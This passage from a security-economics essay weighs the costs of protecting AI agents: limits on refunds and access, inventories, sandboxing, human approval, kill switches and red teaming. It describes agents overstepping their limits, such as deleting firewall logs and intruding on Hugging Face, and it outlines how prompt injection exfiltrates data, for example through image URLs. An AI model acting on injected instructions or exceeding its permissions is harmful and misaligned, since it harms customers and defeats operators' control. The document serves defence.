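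A higher chance of attack also changes how much the firm itself should spend on security. Suppose a successful attack would cost a firm $2 million and half of all attacks would succeed. By Gordon and Loeb's formula, with the figures used earlier, the firm should spend nothing extra on security if the chance of being attacked is 5%, but about $124,000 if it is 50%. Only the chance of attack has changed, so the firm can't tell from its own records that it should act until the attacks arrive.

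More attacks also weaken the case for waiting until attackers reveal the weak points. In the earlier example of a firm with five ways in, waiting cost $120,000 over five years, less than the $250,000 cost of blocking them all, because attackers could profit from only two. If AI made all five profitable, waiting would cost $225,000, still slightly less than blocking. If attacks also came twice a year instead of once, waiting would cost $300,000, which is more than blocking.

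AI also shortens the time between learning of a flaw and exploiting it. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 study in which people took about three weeks, on average, to turn a flaw into a working exploit. They report that in tests, some of the most advanced models, given a short description of a flaw, could already take over a vulnerable system unaided in a noticeable share of cases. An organisation that installs a patch after 43 days is exposed for 22 days if the exploit takes three weeks to write, and for 42 days if it takes one day. After the theft, Binance's co-founder Changpeng Zhao gave a similar reason for patching quickly, according to EconoTimes' *Zhao Urges Outbound Monitoring as AI Speeds Vulnerability Searches* (2026).

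Faster searching is especially dangerous for organisations that lose track of what they own. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in a tool it used to build websites. Staff patched their systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the break-in. Years earlier, an audit had recommended automated patching and a proper inventory, and the company had done neither. Murphy and Stone think less determined attackers might have missed the one forgotten system. AI tools that search for targets automatically make that less likely, and a forgotten agent with a working password is at least as useful to an attacker as a forgotten server.

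These arguments are predictions, and they depend on attackers having capable models that will help them. IBM's figures are consistent with these predictions so far. AI-driven attacks in its survey rose by 56% in a year, and breaches in which attackers used AI cost an average of $6.04 million, compared with $5.03 million for other breaches. That difference could also arise if attackers who use AI choose richer victims. Murphy and Stone expect trailing-edge firms to invest more only after suffering serious damage. Even that may be optimistic, since many of the breached organisations in IBM's surveys did not plan to spend more.

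### Reasons waiting might cost less

Renting an AI model from its maker helps the defender because the maker fixes it centrally, with no patch lag, as with other web-based services. Organisations that run a model on their own machines have to replace it themselves. But IBM found similar rates of security incidents among organisations using open-source models and those using outside suppliers. The benefit of central fixes may be small because so many incidents start in the connected software, which customers manage. Rehberger also points out that many companies rely on the same few models, so an attack that works against one company may work against many.

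Defenders can also use AI to find flaws. Murphy and Stone mention a bug that Google's AI discovered in SQLite, a widely used database program, which developers fixed before release, so users did not have to do anything. They also cite Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), who argued that extra effort on both sides helps attackers when effort is low and defenders when it is high. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders search independently and find the same share, and defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they found and defenders missed. On average, that leaves them 9 flaws if each side finds 10%, 25 if each finds 50%, and 9 if each finds 90%.

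| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

AI might move a company like Google to the bottom of this table. But an organisation that still fixes only 10% of its flaws while attackers find 90% would leave attackers 81 of every 100 flaws to use. Better tools therefore make waiting less harmful only for organisations that use them, or whose suppliers fix the flaws and deliver the fixes automatically.

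Whether waiting is reasonable also depends on how fast an organisation can limit an agent. Removing an agent's access to a database can take minutes and doesn't require a test copy of the system or a night-time restart. Waiting therefore looks much more reasonable than it does with urgent patches, which organisations need weeks to install. However, someone has to know which access to remove, and the agent's users may object if their work depends on that access. Binance's experience also suggests that when an organisation can easily tighten permissions, it can easily loosen them too.

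Finally, the worst cases may not be typical of what most organisations face. Moody's knew of no attack campaign as large as the incidents at AI laboratories. The Binance theft was enormous, but people planned it over five months and used the AI tool for only part of it. A small firm that lets an agent sort its invoices has little reason to expect either kind of attack this year.

### Which conditions for waiting still hold

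In the models where waiting is worthwhile, the defender can move its protection before the next attack, it sees the attacks, and no single loss is ruinous. Agents best meet the first condition, because a company that learns someone has misused an agent can cut the agent's access the same day. It is then far less likely to be caught by the same method the next day than a company with an unpatched server.

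Fast changes between attacks don't help much once an attack has started. At Binance, the thieves emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency in four minutes. They were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft, even though the company was trying to stop them. A script, not an AI agent, made those withdrawals, but an agent with permission to move money could act just as quickly.

Attacks through agents are harder to see, because an agent that follows an outsider's instructions uses access the company gave it, so its actions can look like ordinary work. Many organisations would not know where to look, given how much shadow AI they report. Good records help afterwards, as the 17,600 logged actions at Hugging Face show, but that intrusion had gone on for two and a half days. People may also hide what they know. Segal points out that an employee tricked during a secret job interview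 has to admit to job hunting to report it. A company that counts on learning from attacks may therefore hear about them late, or assume it is safe because nobody has reported one.

Whether the loss is bearable depends on the company as well as the agent. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses, and *Binance Names Justin Yek CFO* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company had replaced about 98% of the missing value by 4 November. Few companies could replace that much of a $6.3 billion loss. A company's ability to survive also does not help outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no say in how someone else ran their agents.

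Unlike the other two conditions, the size of the possible loss is largely the organisation's own choice. Suppose an agent can issue refunds of up to $50 each and no more than 100 a day. Someone who hijacks it for a week can take at most $35,000, so the company could reasonably wait for signs of abuse before paying for stronger protection, as long as it notices them. If the hijacking lasted 393 days, the average for the BRICKSTORM intrusions, the loss could reach nearly $2 million. If the agent had no limit on what it can pay out, the first attack could empty the account, and the company might go out of business before it could improve its security.

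## What can be secured before the first exploit

Even before anyone has found a flaw to patch, a company can cap how much money its agent may pay out in an hour, which limits the damage whatever method an attacker later uses. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports a talk in which Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, urged organisations to measure how fast they limit an attack instead of how fast they patch. O'Brien listed steps they could take before they learn of any vulnerability, such as tying every action by an agent to a named person. *Frontier AI* (2026), published in June by New Zealand's NCSC, similarly advises that effective security controls remain the best defence while AI keeps finding new flaws.

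### Knowing which agents exist

Since staff often adopt AI tools without approval, an organisation first needs an inventory of its agents, showing who is responsible for each and which passwords, keys and other credentials it holds. Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint advice in May, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It recommends regularly checking the inventory against the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent that is not listed. Refusing access helps keep the inventory complete, because employees will find that unlisted agents don't work.

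The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also wants each agent to have its own identity, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). If five agents share one account, cutting off a hijacked agent also stops the other four, and the records don't show which agent did what.

A company with two agents can keep the inventory in a spreadsheet. A large company may need months to find every credential, and some staff will lose tools they rely on. If approving a new agent takes weeks, people may run one on a personal account, where the company cannot see what it does.

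### Less access, for less time

Least privilege means giving a user, program or agent only the access its task needs. ASD and its partners describe an agent that installs patches and has permission to change almost any file. Someone without administrator rights asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. If it had been able to change only the programs it was meant to update, it could not have deleted the logs, however the request was worded.

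OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes free advice on software security, extends the idea to "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains this as giving an agent only as much freedom to act as a safe, bounded task requires. An agent might need to read every order without needing to decide by itself which ones to cancel.

Organisations can also make credentials expire quickly. A thief could use a stolen 90-day password for as long as three months, but a one-hour token for an hour at most. Short expiry helps much less if the attacker controls the agent itself, because the agent will keep receiving new tokens. The system that issues tokens therefore has to check every request for a new one, and someone has to be able to make it stop issuing them.

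These measures take engineering work, and they can stop an agent halfway through a task because its token has expired or nobody foresaw that it would need a particular file. The easy fix is to give the agent wider access. In another of the agencies' examples, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and never reviews the decision. An attacker who gets into a minor tool connected to the agent can then approve payments.

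### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three abilities that together let an outsider steal data through an agent: seeing private data, reading material that outsiders can write, and sending information out. The outsider can write a message that instructs the agent to fetch the data and send it away. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks this kind of theft.

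The ability to send data out is the easiest of the three to overlook. If an agent can load an image from any web address, an attacker can have it request one from the attacker's server with stolen text added to the address, and the server will record the text. One tool connecting agents to GitHub had all three abilities by itself. It could read public reports that anyone could file, see private code, and propose changes in public.

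Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had found attacks of this kind, including ChatGPT, Slack and several versions of Microsoft's Copilot. The makers promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This fix doesn't require recognising every malicious message, which nobody can yet do reliably. Willison is scornful of filters sold as catching 95% of attacks. The list shows that the attack works on many products and that blocking the route is practical, but not how often criminals use the attack.

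A customer-support agent has all three abilities because it reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and writes back. A company can split the work so that the customer's words never reach the part that can see private data. One agent reads the email and produces only an order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list. An ordinary program checks that these are valid, looks up the order, and sends a standard reply to the address already on file.

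Avoiding the lethal trifecta makes an agent less useful. A customer whose problem is not on the list has to wait for a person, and the standard replies may be unhelpful. Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people don't appreciate how much the trifecta restricts what agents can be used for. Avoiding it also prevents only data theft. An agent with no access to private data could still pay out money or delete files on a stranger's instructions.

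### Isolation

A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can run programs without reaching the rest of an organisation's systems. The NCSC recommends sandboxes for riskier agents, with network connections blocked by default and a short list of exceptions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) adds that machines should be single-use where possible, and that agents should communicate with each other only through intended channels. (Since September, an executive order has required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.) The agents that broke into Hugging Face had used an unapproved message board, so the advice about channels addresses a problem that has already occurred.

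Isolation also matters between agents. The six agencies describe a support agent that sorts customers' tickets and relies on a scheduling tool from another company. An attacker compromises the tool, uses permissions the agent received at start-up, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Isolating the agents from each other and checking each request afresh would have confined the attacker to tickets.

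An isolated agent can't look things up on unapproved websites, and someone has to handle requests for exceptions. An approved site can also become a way out if it lets anyone upload files. Sandboxes have flaws too. The three US agencies advise organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes, so organisations need other limits in addition to isolation.

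### How much a refund agent can lose

In this invented example, an online shop has an agent that reads support emails and issues refunds. The most it can lose in refunds if someone hijacks the agent is

maximum loss = value per action × actions per hour × hours until stopped

At first the payment system accepts up to 1,000 refunds an hour, each of up to $500. A hijacking could go on for 24 hours before anyone stopped it, so the shop could lose $12 million. The shop then adds three limits.

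| Limits in place | Largest refund | Refunds per hour | Hours until stopped | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | $500 | 1,000 | 24 | $12,000,000 |
| Hourly limit | $500 | 100 | 24 | $1,200,000 |
| Hourly limit and faster stop | $500 | 100 | 4 | $200,000 |
| All three | $50 | 100 | 4 | $20,000 |

The limits hold whether the attacker used prompt injection, a stolen password or a previously unknown flaw, but only if the payment system enforces them. An instruction to the agent never to refund more than $50 isn't enough, because an attacker may persuade the agent to ignore it. The hourly limit also has to cover all the shop's agents together, or ten agents could pay out ten times as much.

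The cost of the limits depends on the shop's ordinary business. Suppose it receives 600 refund requests a day and never more than 80 in an hour. The hourly limit then costs almost nothing. If one request in ten is for more than $50, the lowest value limit sends 60 a day to a member of staff. At five minutes each and $30 an hour, that costs about $55,000 a year.

With the other two limits in place, the $50 limit reduces the maximum loss by $180,000, so it pays for itself only if the chance of a hijacking that takes the full amount is above about 30% a year. If it had been the shop's only limit, it would have reduced the maximum loss by $10.8 million, and a chance of 0.5% a year would have been enough. Because the three numbers multiply, each limit is worth less once the others are in place, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest.

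A limit of $100 might suit this shop better. If only 3% of requests exceed it, checking them costs about $16,000 a year, and the maximum loss per hijacking is $40,000. Lowering the limit to $50 would cost another $38,000 a year and save at most $20,000 per hijacking.

An attacker can also use the limits against the shop by filling the hourly quota with false refunds, which leaves genuine customers waiting for theirs. A patient thief might take only 60 refunds a day, at $50 each. That would raise the shop's usual number by a tenth, which might escape notice, and would total $90,000 in 30 days. To catch it, someone would have to compare refunds with the goods customers had sent back.

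### Losses that the limits miss

A limit on refunds doesn't protect data. Suppose the shop has 200,000 customers and the agent can search all their records. A hijacker could have it send out names, addresses and order histories without issuing any refunds. The shop can stop paying refunds after four hours and may recover some of the money, but it can't take back a copied address list. The harm from the leak falls mostly on the customers.

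The shop can limit a leak in the same way, by counting records instead of dollars. If the order system releases one record for each ticket and no more than 100 an hour, a hijacker can take at most 400 in four hours. To enforce the one-record limit, the system has to check which ticket the agent is working on. An agent with a general search box could reveal thousands of records in a single action.

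Other harms are harder to count. The agent could delete orders, send customers a convincing message with a fraudulent link, or give an attacker a route to another system that has no limits.

### Approval by a person

A company can require a person's approval before an agent takes an action that nobody can undo. ASD and its partners add that the system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because a hijacked agent could otherwise decide that none do. Their examples are deleting important records and sending data out of the network.

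Human approval works only if the reviewer reads each request. Suppose an agent asks for approval 400 times a day and nearly every request is harmless. At 30 seconds each, the reviews take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the reviewer learns to click yes. If the agent asks only about the ten actions that can't be reversed, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each and finish in under an hour. Makers of agents seem to find constant requests too burdensome. Willison notes that Anthropic has made auto mode the default on three of its paid plans. In that mode, its coding agent Claude Code takes many steps without asking.

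Some evidence suggests that human review helps. *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, summarises an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute credited human review and good security practice with limiting the damage in a test case, and considered human vigilance more important than technical barriers where agents are more capable. But this is only one case, and people were presumably paying attention. A shop that relied on vigilance would need people to stay alert even overnight, whereas the payment system enforces its hourly limit at all times.

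### Records and a way to stop the agent

Logs don't prevent an attack, but without them the shop can't tell which refunds were false or whose data was taken. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they can't change their own logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. They also admit that agents' logs are huge and repetitive, which makes them costly to store and hard to search. Logs of support emails are also full of customers' personal details, so the logs themselves need protection.

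The four hours in the refund example depend on someone being able and allowed to stop the agent. In September 2026 attackers broke into the Dutch Institute of Vulnerability Disclosure, then used AI agents to carry out the rest of the attack. According to Symantec's timeline, reported by Coker, detection took 19 minutes, the response began 19 hours later, and containment took another nine hours. If the shop took that long to stop its agent, its maximum loss would be about $140,000 instead of $20,000.

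At the Dutch institute, two-thirds of the time passed between detection and response. Perfect monitoring could have saved only 19 minutes, while giving staff permission to act at once might have saved most of a day. CISA has since called for faster containment and advance authorisation (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

Stopping an agent means withdrawing its credentials, ending its open sessions and cutting its network connection. A company should test this before it needs to, because withdrawing a password may not end a session that began earlier. It also has to keep enough people who can do the agent's work by hand. If a shop has dismissed its support staff, its night manager will hesitate to stop the agent over what may be a false alarm.

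### What has to wait for a particular flaw

Some protection, such as patching, depends on knowing what the flaw is. An agent relies on ordinary software that needs patches, including connectors, the programs that link it to email, orders and payments. A company can set a patching deadline in advance, for instance the three days that CISA gives federal agencies for the most dangerous flaws, and make sure that its inventory lists the connectors.

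Even a strict patching deadline leaves systems exposed for a time. O'Brien said that the first reported attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, a flaw disclosed in October 2026, came 19 minutes after the announcement. Amazon detected one attempt four days before the announcement. Quick patching also conflicts with another recommendation from the six agencies, to let AI agents use only approved versions of their tools, because someone has to approve each new version first. A small connector may also come from a maker that nobody has checked.

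A temporary blocking rule can give partial protection until a patch arrives. If a connector leaks data when it opens a certain kind of attachment, the shop can reject such attachments. This will annoy genuine customers who send them, and somebody has to remember to remove the rule. Blocking works better against a flaw like this than against prompt injection, because an attacker can reword an injected prompt but may have no other way to trigger the flaw. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) advises organisations that can't patch promptly to remove the system or find another control.

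When an organisation shares details of an attack, others can prepare before they are attacked themselves. NIST, the NSA and CISA recommend that organisations set up a channel for reports from outsiders, coordinate with those affected, tell the government and publish what they can. But the organisation that shares bears the legal costs and the embarrassment, while others get most of the benefit. If the critics are right about incentives, we should expect organisations to share too little.

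### Finding out before anyone gets hurt

A red team, like the tiger teams of the 1970s, attacks a system with its owner's permission. It can give an organisation some of the evidence that would otherwise come only from a real attack, but a failed attempt proves little, as the 1972 panel warned. If a red team sends the refund agent 300 malicious emails and none succeeds, the success rate for emails of that kind is probably below 1%, but a real attacker may write a different kind. ASD and its partners acknowledge that small changes in wording can change the results of current agent tests, and that these tests only partly reflect real conditions.

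Testing the limits on an agent is more conclusive than testing the model, because the results don't depend on how clever the team's test emails are. If refunds are limited to 100 an hour, the team can assume that an attacker already controls the agent, send the payment system 101 refund requests in an hour, and see whether it refuses the last one. The team can then ring the night manager and time how long the agent takes to stop.

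The three US agencies recommend using both people and AI systems as red teams, but AI systems only where stray actions couldn't harm anything critical. The Hugging Face incident shows why that condition matters. A shop can run the exercise on a copy of its systems with invented customers, though the copy costs money to build and will never match the real systems exactly.

Organisations can learn from near-misses without first suffering a loss. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that caused no incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the refund agent tries to pay out $4,000 and the payment system blocks the payment, nobody loses anything, and the shop can learn that something is wrong, but only if the system records blocked payments and someone reads the records.

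The definition covers agents that act without instructions, and the agencies treat an action that results from prompt injection as instructed. A company that copied the wording would therefore leave out malicious emails that nearly worked, but it should count these as well as uninstructed actions. It should also expect the number of near-misses to rise when staff start reporting them properly. If managers punish people for a higher count, staff will soon report fewer.

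### What the official advice has behind it

| Guidance | Status and audience | Advice that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| ASD and partners, May 2026 | For organisations that build, sell or run agents | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
| UK NCSC, August 2026 | Interim, for organisations that build or run agents | Don't rely only on the model's own safeguards |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Voluntary, mainly for those training and testing agents | Expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses |
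| OWASP's list for 2026 | For those who build and defend agents | Give agents the least freedom they need |

OWASP announced its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025 (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). OWASP says more than 100 specialists contributed. NIST is writing detailed sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but these were still only proposed in October 2026.

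All four want organisations to restrict what agents can reach or do. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because CISA, the NSA and the UK's NCSC helped write the May guidance and then published their own advice. They differ most over which tasks agents should be given. Read strictly, the May guidance would rule out the refund agent, since customers' records are sensitive. ASD (2026) repeated the restriction in August after an incident with an agent. The NCSC's August advice is more permissive, asking organisations to match an agent's freedom to the risk they can tolerate. Earlier in the year, the NCSC had said that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if its owner can't understand, monitor or contain it (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*).

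Few measurements support this advice. ASD and its partners cite no comparison between organisations that followed their recommendations and those that didn't. Patching deadlines have the best support, which comes from US federal agencies' record of fixing flaws on time. The evidence for basic precautions, from the study of Israeli firms, is weaker, and the evidence for access controls on AI systems, from IBM's survey, is weaker still. These findings probably still apply when attackers use AI, because CISA reports that they use the same techniques against the same flaws, only faster and on a larger scale.

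Many cases support separating the three abilities of the trifecta, but very few support human review. Limits on the rate and value of actions need less evidence than the other measures. For example, a payment system that allows only 100 refunds an hour applies that limit to every attacker, and the shop can test it in an afternoon.

### How each view would order the spending

People who blame late security on habits and incentives would distrust any plan to add protection later. They would require the limits, the inventory and a tested way to stop the agent before it is switched on, and would charge any losses to the department that wanted it. They would also protect customers' data before the shop's refunds, since the shop already has enough reason to protect its own money.

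People who think waiting is often sensible would start with the hourly limit, which costs almost nothing and makes the first loss bearable. Next they would pay for logs and a modest red-team exercise, because both show where further spending would help. They might put off the $50 limit and the full-time reviewer until near-misses suggested that someone was trying to hijack the agent. But by their own reasoning, they should remove the agent's access to the full customer database at once, because a leak can't be reversed and the shop might not hear of it for months.

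If the main problem is lack of capacity, the best measures need no daily attention. A small firm would benefit from running fewer agents, buying a login service that makes credentials expire automatically, and having its payment company enforce payment limits. Human approval would be the lowest priority, since it takes staff time that the firm is short of, and an overworked reviewer is likely to approve whatever appears on the screen.
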